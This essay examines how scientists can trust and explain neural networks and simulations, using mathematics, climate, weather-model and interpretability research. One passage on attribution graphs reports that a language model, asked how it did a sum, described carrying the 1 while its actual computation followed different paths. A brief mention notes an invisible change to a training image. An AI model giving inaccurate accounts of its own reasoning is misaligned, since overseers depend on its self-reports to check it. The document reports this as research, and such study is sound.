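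PRIMO, a method for making sharper images, illustrates how hard the condition for new results is to meet. It learns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details usually accompany coarse ones, and uses these patterns to fill gaps in the data. Researchers have used it to make an image of M87's black hole that is twice as sharp as the earlier one. Doboszewski and Elder do not trust details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because nothing independent confirms them. PRIMO also relies on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the same 2017 observations, so its agreement with the earlier image is not fully independent evidence. It does not currently use a deep network, and its main weakness comes from its training simulations.

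### Instruments, experts and networks

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but argues that the usual reasons for relying on something do not apply to these networks. A good score on test data is not enough, because the test data normally come from the same source as the training data, and networks that score equally well can behave very differently in use. Many fields also have so many rare and extreme events that even a large test will miss some important ones.

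Duede then considers scientific instruments. A Geiger counter works because a particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas, which frees more electrons until there is a measurable charge. Because a physical process connects such a device to the world, people can rely on it without understanding it, as astronomers relied on telescopes before they had an adequate theory of lenses. Other instruments, including simulations, carry out a procedure, and Duede thinks we can trust these because we know the mathematical principles behind the procedure and when they apply. A network also carries out a procedure, but nobody chose the principles behind it, and nobody knows whether there are any that people could state.

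Trusting a network's answers is also unlike trusting an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician says there is a proof, but this is reasonable only if somebody in the chain of authority can examine the proof. Even if a network has something like reasons for its answers, nobody can examine them.

Duede concludes that justified trust in networks belongs to a new category, but doesn't say in detail what it consists of. His contrast between networks and simulations seems overdrawn, because modellers also tune many numbers in a climate model until the output looks right, and no well-established principle justifies each value. His contrast with telescopes is more convincing, although a network that processes images from a camera also has a physical connection to the world. A lens treats all light of the same kind in the same way, so tests on a few objects reveal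 a good deal about others. Tests on a network don't guarantee this, as Koh and Liang demonstrated by making an invisible change to a training image.

### Hypotheses that people justify in another way

These difficulties arise when scientists treat a network's output as a finding. Duede has also argued that in other contexts opacity does not prevent scientists from gaining knowledge, because a network can suggest a hypothesis that they then justify by other means.

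The first comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the knot is bent or stretched. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and nobody had proved a connection between the two kinds for the knots in this study. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, which suggested that the two kinds were connected. They then measured how much each input affected the predictions, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these three to define a new quantity, the knot's natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. A computer search turned up counterexamples, so they revised the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the theorem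 is certain regardless of how they came up with the idea.

The other example is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities describing stress in the ground, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

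Discovery is less completely separated from justification here, because there is no proof. The three quantities match the network's predictions, so they summarise the network well. To justify a theory of aftershocks, geophysicists have to test the quantities against earthquakes and connect them to the physics of rock. They can do this without first working out how the network reaches its predictions.

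Duede's solution is not available to everyone. A weather forecaster wants a forecast to use, not a hypothesis to test over the next few years. People who plan sea walls likewise need a sea-level figure for 2100 that they can use without testing it first.

### Who sets the standards

Ratti instead asks how much control scientists keep over their methods, borrowing two conditions from a debate about autonomous weapons. Scientists have epistemic control over a method if it responds to the standards of their field and if some of them can trace how it reaches its results. For example, biologists have much control over the standard procedure for copying DNA, since they can check each stage against accepted benchmarks and explain how it contributed to the outcome. Control comes in degrees, and it does not guarantee success, because a method that is easy to follow may still be a bad one.

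Ratti argues that people still decide what data to collect and what counts as good performance, and so disputes Humphreys's view that computers push people out of the centre of science. Suppose one network finds 95 of 100 tumours and raises 60 false alarms, while another finds 80 and raises only 5. Which is better depends on how bad it is to miss a tumour compared with alarming a healthy patient. The reliabilist's phrase "trustworthy results most of the time" obscures this judgement, which people cannot settle by testing.

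But people who choose the standard a network must meet still do not control how the network meets it. Ratti accepts that their control is only partial, and adds that networks also influence people's standards. Biologists who adopt networks that classify tumours without revealing a mechanism may come to value classification more and mechanisms less. Tests of reliability would not detect this change, because every classification could be correct.

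## Recovering explanations from simulations and neural networks

Biologists who want the mechanism behind a network's classification, and climate modellers who want the reason for a well-tested projection, have to do further work to find it. They can simplify the model, take it apart, or experiment on it from the outside.

### Smaller models and switched-off processes

Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so any warming should cause further warming. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald studied this effect with a model of a single column of air, which had no winds, oceans or seasons. Doubling the model's carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 1.33 °C when they kept the amount of vapour fixed, and by 2.36 °C when they let it increase with the air's capacity to hold it. The model includes this effect but leaves out nearly everything that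 makes a climate simulation hard to follow.

Modellers can also keep the large model and switch off one process. In 1999 Alex Hall and Manabe ran two versions of a global model of the atmosphere and ocean. In one, the radiation calculation always used the same amounts of water vapour, however humid the simulated air became. Doubling the carbon dioxide eventually warmed this version by 1.05 °C and the ordinary version by 3.38 °C.

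The 2.33 degrees of warming that water vapour adds depends on the other processes at work, so the total cannot be neatly split between vapour and everything else. In the energy balance that Zelinka and colleagues used, the warming is −F/λ. With F at 3.6 watts per square metre, λ is about −3.43 without the vapour's effect and −1.07 with it. Suppose another process, such as melting ice, adds 0.3 to λ. That raises the warming by about 0.1 degrees if the vapour's effect is off, and by 1.3 degrees if it is on. The effects on temperature do not add up the way the contributions to λ do, because λ is in the denominator. Comparing two runs can reveal this interaction, but explaining it requires the equation.

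Neither method is reliable by itself. A small model may produce the right pattern for a reason that plays no part in the large one. Switching off a process in the large model tests for this, but only if somebody has already identified the process and the code keeps it separate. The altered model may also behave oddly, since modellers tuned its other parts with the process switched on. Climate scientists therefore use hierarchies of models, which according to *Investigating Inductive Biases for Machine Learning Emulation of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2026) range from full Earth system models down to idealised dynamical cores. The climate scientist Isaac Held compared them in 2005 to the bacteria, fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Those organisms are related to more complicated ones by evolution, but climate modellers have to build that relationship into their simpler models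 themselves.

### A network that adds with trigonometry

Simplifying a neural network is harder because nobody wrote its processes as separate pieces of code. Researchers first have to identify the pieces. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call this mechanistic interpretation and contrast it with functional interpretation, which describes how the output depends on the input without describing the individual operations.

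Neel Nanda and colleagues gave an unusually complete mechanistic account of a neural network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They built a small network like a one-layer language model and trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got the others right too.

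Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and going past 113 leads back to the start. The network combines the angles with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

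It uses a matching identity for the sine, then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score too close to the right one. In arithmetic modulo 7, 3 + 5 is 1. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 both score 0.62. Adding up the scores for k = 1, 2 and 3 gives the right answer 3 and every wrong answer −0.5. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies out of a possible 56. When they deleted any one of the five, the network's performance fell sharply. Deleting any of the other 51 made little difference or helped slightly.

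The account also explains this network's grokking, its sudden late improvement on new examples. The trigonometric method had been developing gradually and measurably before the jump. The jump came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

The explanation covers every input to this network, but it doesn't apply to all networks that do the task. Later in 2023, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that fairly small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different method, which averages the two positions on the circle. Modular addition is also a very favourable case, because people already knew the right answers and the trigonometry.

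### Attribution graphs

Language models do many things by methods that nobody knows in advance. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a way of tracing how a model arrives at its next token. Because a model's representations are distributed across many nodes, they first trained a second network to re-express the nodes' activity using a much larger set of features, up to 30 million, of which only a few are active at a time. People can often label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

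The researchers then substituted these features for the corresponding parts of the original to build a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, and discarded the weak connections. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from prompt to answer. To check it, they suppressed or amplified features inside the original model and saw whether its output changed as the graph implied.

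One of their graphs traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total as near 92. In another, features that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 produce a last digit of 5. Together, the paths give 95. Some of the same features were active when the model had to supply the year of a journal's 36th volume, which implicitly requires the same sum. A model's written reasoning need not record how it reached its answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1 rather than combining these two paths.

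The researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Reading a graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The replacement model was also an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller language model, the best version chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore added correction terms to each prompt's graph for whatever the features missed, and these terms have no interpretation. They also took as given which earlier tokens the model drew on at each point, so the graphs don't explain this, though it is sometimes what a person wants explained.

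In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a more compact description of how a model performs one task, breaking lines in fixed-width text. The model has to detect when the next word will not fit. Many features each respond to a range of character counts, but together they trace a curve, and a position along it represents the number of characters in the line so far. The model compares this position with the line width. The character count is the kind of higher-level quantity that researchers usually lack for large networks.

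*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (November 2026) extends this work from text to weather by applying a similar set of sparse features to GraphCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind. One feature is associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and another with the spin of the air near the surface. In forecasts of seven tropical cyclones, amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in air pressure by between 2 and 75 per cent, with a median of 51 per cent. Changing the spin feature reduced it by between 15 and 71 per cent, with a median of 42 per cent. The error was measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

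These figures show that the network uses the features to determine how strong a storm becomes. But a forecaster might not have been able to correct the forecasts beforehand, because the figures are for whichever strength of intervention worked best for each storm. Other features also affected the forecasts but had no ordinary physical meaning, and seemed to reflect the mesh of points on which GraphCast computes. A complete explanation of a forecast would have to include these features, even though they give no information about the atmosphere.

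Schliesser worries that with language models we lose one of the best ways to learn from disasters, working backwards from the failure. Airliners carry recorders for this purpose, and he sees no equivalent for language models. But developers can record a model's whole calculation. Interpreting the record is difficult, and this remains a serious problem if attribution graphs help with only a quarter of short prompts.

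### Invented weather

Researchers can also study a network as they would an animal or a chemical, by disturbing it and observing the response. AI weather models suit this method because physics predicts how the atmosphere should respond. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) experimented on Pangu-Weather to test whether it had learned something like atmospheric physics or only which weather patterns tend to follow which. The network had been trained on ERA5 weather data from 1979 to 2017.

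They needed a calm background in which to place a disturbance, and chose the average weather of a season. The network would normally make this average drift. They therefore calculated the drift over one step and subtracted it every time:

new x = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, x̄ is the seasonal average, N(x) is the network's forecast from x, and f is any added heating. If x starts at the average and f is zero, nothing changes, so any change must come from the disturbance.

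In one experiment, they heated the tropical air by a tenth of a degree a day. Waves spread from the heated region into both hemispheres over the next 20 days, as they do in classical studies. In another, they placed a trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific, and storms formed downstream of it and behind it.

The hardest test started with an area of low pressure at a height of about five kilometres and no wind around it, a situation that does not occur in nature. After an hour, the air was flowing inwards at about 5 metres per second. By three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning to the right, and by six hours it was blowing almost along the lines of equal pressure. The Earth's rotation should turn the wind in this way over roughly this time.

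In the last experiment, on hurricanes, weak areas of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic died out, while those that started more than about 5 hectopascals below normal grew quickly. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour from the initial state, a disturbance that had previously grown into a hurricane decayed. Hall and Manabe's experiment was similar, but they knew which equations the vapour entered, whereas Pangu-Weather has no equation for the heat that vapour releases when it condenses. Hakim and Masanam claim only that the model has learned an association between moisture and hurricanes.

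The turning wind is better evidence than the hurricanes that the network learned physics, because the network could hardly have copied it from similar cases. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training ruled that out, but no disturbance did. However, they judged the agreement mostly by eye and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

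Later tests have been stricter. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of another network, FourCastNet, after removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data. A version trained without any of these cyclones could not forecast the strongest storms, although its forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as before. When the cyclones were removed from only one ocean basin, the network had some success there, apparently by applying what it had learned from storms elsewhere. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) sets up idealised tests, including one with a uniformly warmer ocean, for NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional dynamical core with learned components. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) sets out the kind of direct comparison that Hakim and Masanam left for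 later. It takes disturbances that grow fast in the AI model FuXi and puts them into a physics-based model, where they should also grow fast if FuXi represents the physics correctly.

### The missing butterfly effect

In the real atmosphere, a tiny error grows very quickly in thunderstorms and then spreads to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits weather forecasts to about two weeks, however good the measurements are. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces this effect. They ran sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states in both Pangu-Weather and ICON, a physics-based model. The differences were first as large as today's measurement errors, then a thousand times smaller.

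With the larger differences, the two models behaved much alike. With the smaller ones, ICON's forecasts diverged extremely fast for the first few hours. The spread among Pangu-Weather's wind forecasts grew only about threefold in three days, hardly faster than with the larger differences, and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Yet its three-day wind forecasts were slightly more accurate than ICON's.

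Selz and Craig tested six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect* (2026), this time looking for six signs of the effect. Some models again showed no fast error growth. Others did show it, with GraphCast coming closest to ICON, and might have passed a test of growth alone. But in ICON the errors first grew where it was raining, whereas in these models they appeared as noise spread evenly over the map. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the same network on a different type of processor, so it came from the arithmetic and not from anything the networks had learned about storms.

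*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should. The paper also concludes that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but the evidence for this comes mainly from NeuralGCM, because the other three started with small-scale differences that were already about as large as they could get.

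Selz and Craig suspected the training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested this idea on the Lorenz 96 equations, which are far simpler than the atmosphere but still produce the butterfly effect. The equations have 8 slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained twelve networks of identical design on data from this system, half to predict the future and half to predict the past, and varied only how complete the data were.

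Like the AI weather models, networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. They could also predict the past, which should be practically impossible because friction wipes out differences, and a calculation run backwards to restore them also magnifies tiny errors. A network trained on real weather could also predict 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Networks given all the variables at every step behaved much more like the equations. Small errors grew rapidly and the backward predictions blew up, but the forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

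Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse-grained data cause both the missing butterfly effect and the surprising accuracy. The networks learn the average influence of small-scale processes on the large scale without taking on the errors that those processes amplify. If so, errors should grow faster in a weather network trained on finer data, and its forecasts should be worse. Pangu-Weather made a test possible because it consists of four networks with different time steps. Errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but rapidly in the one-hour network, which gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

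This second test is harder to interpret than the first. The one-hour network runs 24 times for each day of forecast, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. It also produced small-scale variation that is almost absent from its training data, and its errors did not always grow fastest where it rained. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 results partly ease the concern about step length, because the networks trained only on the slow variables mostly still missed the effect, even with the shortest steps.

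Even so, this is a good example of explanation without transparency. Although nobody followed a forecast through the weights, researchers can now say what change to the data should bring back rapid error growth, and roughly how much accuracy would be lost. That sort of ability distinguishes understanding why something happens from knowing that it happens.

### From the model to the world

The explanations described so far are of models. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss Sanja Srećković and colleagues' distinction between explaining how a model reached a prediction and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Srećković and colleagues think machine learning hinders both, because a network searches for correlations and has no theory for interpreting them causally.

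The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more optimistic. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that the obstacle to understanding the world with a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. Schelling's model of segregation is simple enough to run on a chessboard, but without evidence about how real households choose where to live, it shows only how segregation could arise. A network that recognises skin cancer is opaque, but a great deal of medical research connects the appearance of a mole with disease. Sullivan contrasts it with a network meant to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, which lacks comparable evidence.

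Hall and Manabe's work on water vapour explained why their model warmed by 3.38 °C, but did not show that the Earth warms for the same reason. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its haze cooled the planet and the air became drier. Brian Soden and colleagues reported in 2002 that a climate model reproduced the drying, and that it matched the observed cooling only when it included the vapour's effect. This evidence made it much more reasonable to apply Hall and Manabe's explanation to the actual climate.

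Beisbart thinks evidence for the link is not enough. In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), he considers a scientist who has trained a network and used it to predict a thunderstorm, and sets out what understanding why the storm occurs would require. There must be a largely correct explanation, which he treats as an argument that leaves out irrelevant information and leads to the storm through a law, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern that unifies many phenomena. The scientist must accept the explanation, have good reason to do so, and be able to use it to work out what would happen in changed cases.

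The scientist usually fails at the start, because all they can state is that the atmosphere was in a certain condition, that it behaves as the network's function describes, and that a storm will therefore follow. That is an argument, but nobody knows whether the function contains a law or a mechanism. The network might predict well by picking up correlations. In that case, the link to the data would be well supported, but there would be no explanation to find.

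Simulations differ in this respect. The climate model HadCM3 is as impossible to follow step by step as a large neural network, but its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it, so its users know that it contains explanatory laws. Beisbart infers that the main problem with networks is the lack of an informative higher-level description, rather than opacity in Humphreys's sense.

Researchers can sometimes supply an explanation. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a short formula that matched its internal values. They found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". That is fair, although training the network also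 yielded the masses, which the researchers had not supplied. The aftershock network of 2018 is a more promising case, because it drew attention to quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant.

Scientists can also learn about causes by running a network several times with different inputs. Beisbart discusses a study in which Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a data-driven climate model with and without human influences on the Earth's energy balance. The model used a collection of decision trees, but a network would have worked too. Only the run with human influences reproduced the observed warming. This supports the conclusion that people caused at least part of it, provided that the model represents the relationship correctly and that the human influences are not merely correlated with another cause missing from the data. Scientists must already know a good deal about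 the climate to be sure that these conditions hold. Even then, the comparison identifies a cause but doesn't show how it produces warming. Hall and Manabe's comparison was more informative because their program also contained the physics that connects vapour to temperature.

Sullivan and Beisbart each have a point, because explanation requires both evidence that a model tracks the world and knowledge of what the model contains. Lacking an explanation can also cause practical problems. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that replaced the convection calculation in a climate model. It was accurate under the conditions it was trained on, but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that it failed because it does not represent the process of convection. Someone who knew what it had learned instead might have predicted where it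 would fail.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people should often build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is about explanations produced after the fact, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model always agreed with the original, Rudin argues, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, it misrepresents the original in one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

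Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may compute them differently, for instance from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. She also describes a set of rules about as accurate as COMPAS on the same Florida records. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They may be unjust, but everyone can see them and argue about them.

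Attribution graphs seem open to the same objection, because the replacement model often disagrees with the original. However, researchers test the graphs by changing features inside the original model. A second model that only imitates the original's outputs cannot be tested this way. These tests support the parts of a graph that the researchers checked, but not the parts covered by correction terms.

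The philosopher Will Fleisher gave a more general reply in 2022. He compares after-the-fact explanations to the idealised models scientists routinely use, which can provide understanding even though they are false in some respects. The pendulum formula, for example, is slightly wrong about every real swing but still shows what the period mainly depends on. The trigonometric account of modular addition even satisfies Rudin's first alternative. It makes the network unnecessary, which is a success for people who wanted to understand the network.

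The comparison is imperfect because the derivation of the pendulum formula also shows where the formula stops working. People who explain a network with a simpler model seldom know where their explanation fails, so they cannot tell a defendant whether it holds in the defendant's case. Where a short list of rules works equally well, as it seems to have done in Florida, there is little reason to reject Rudin's advice. But no such list forecasts the weather, so meteorologists who use Pangu-Weather have to choose between partial explanations and none. An explanation of why it fails to reproduce the butterfly effect is useful to them even if nobody can explain tomorrow's forecast.
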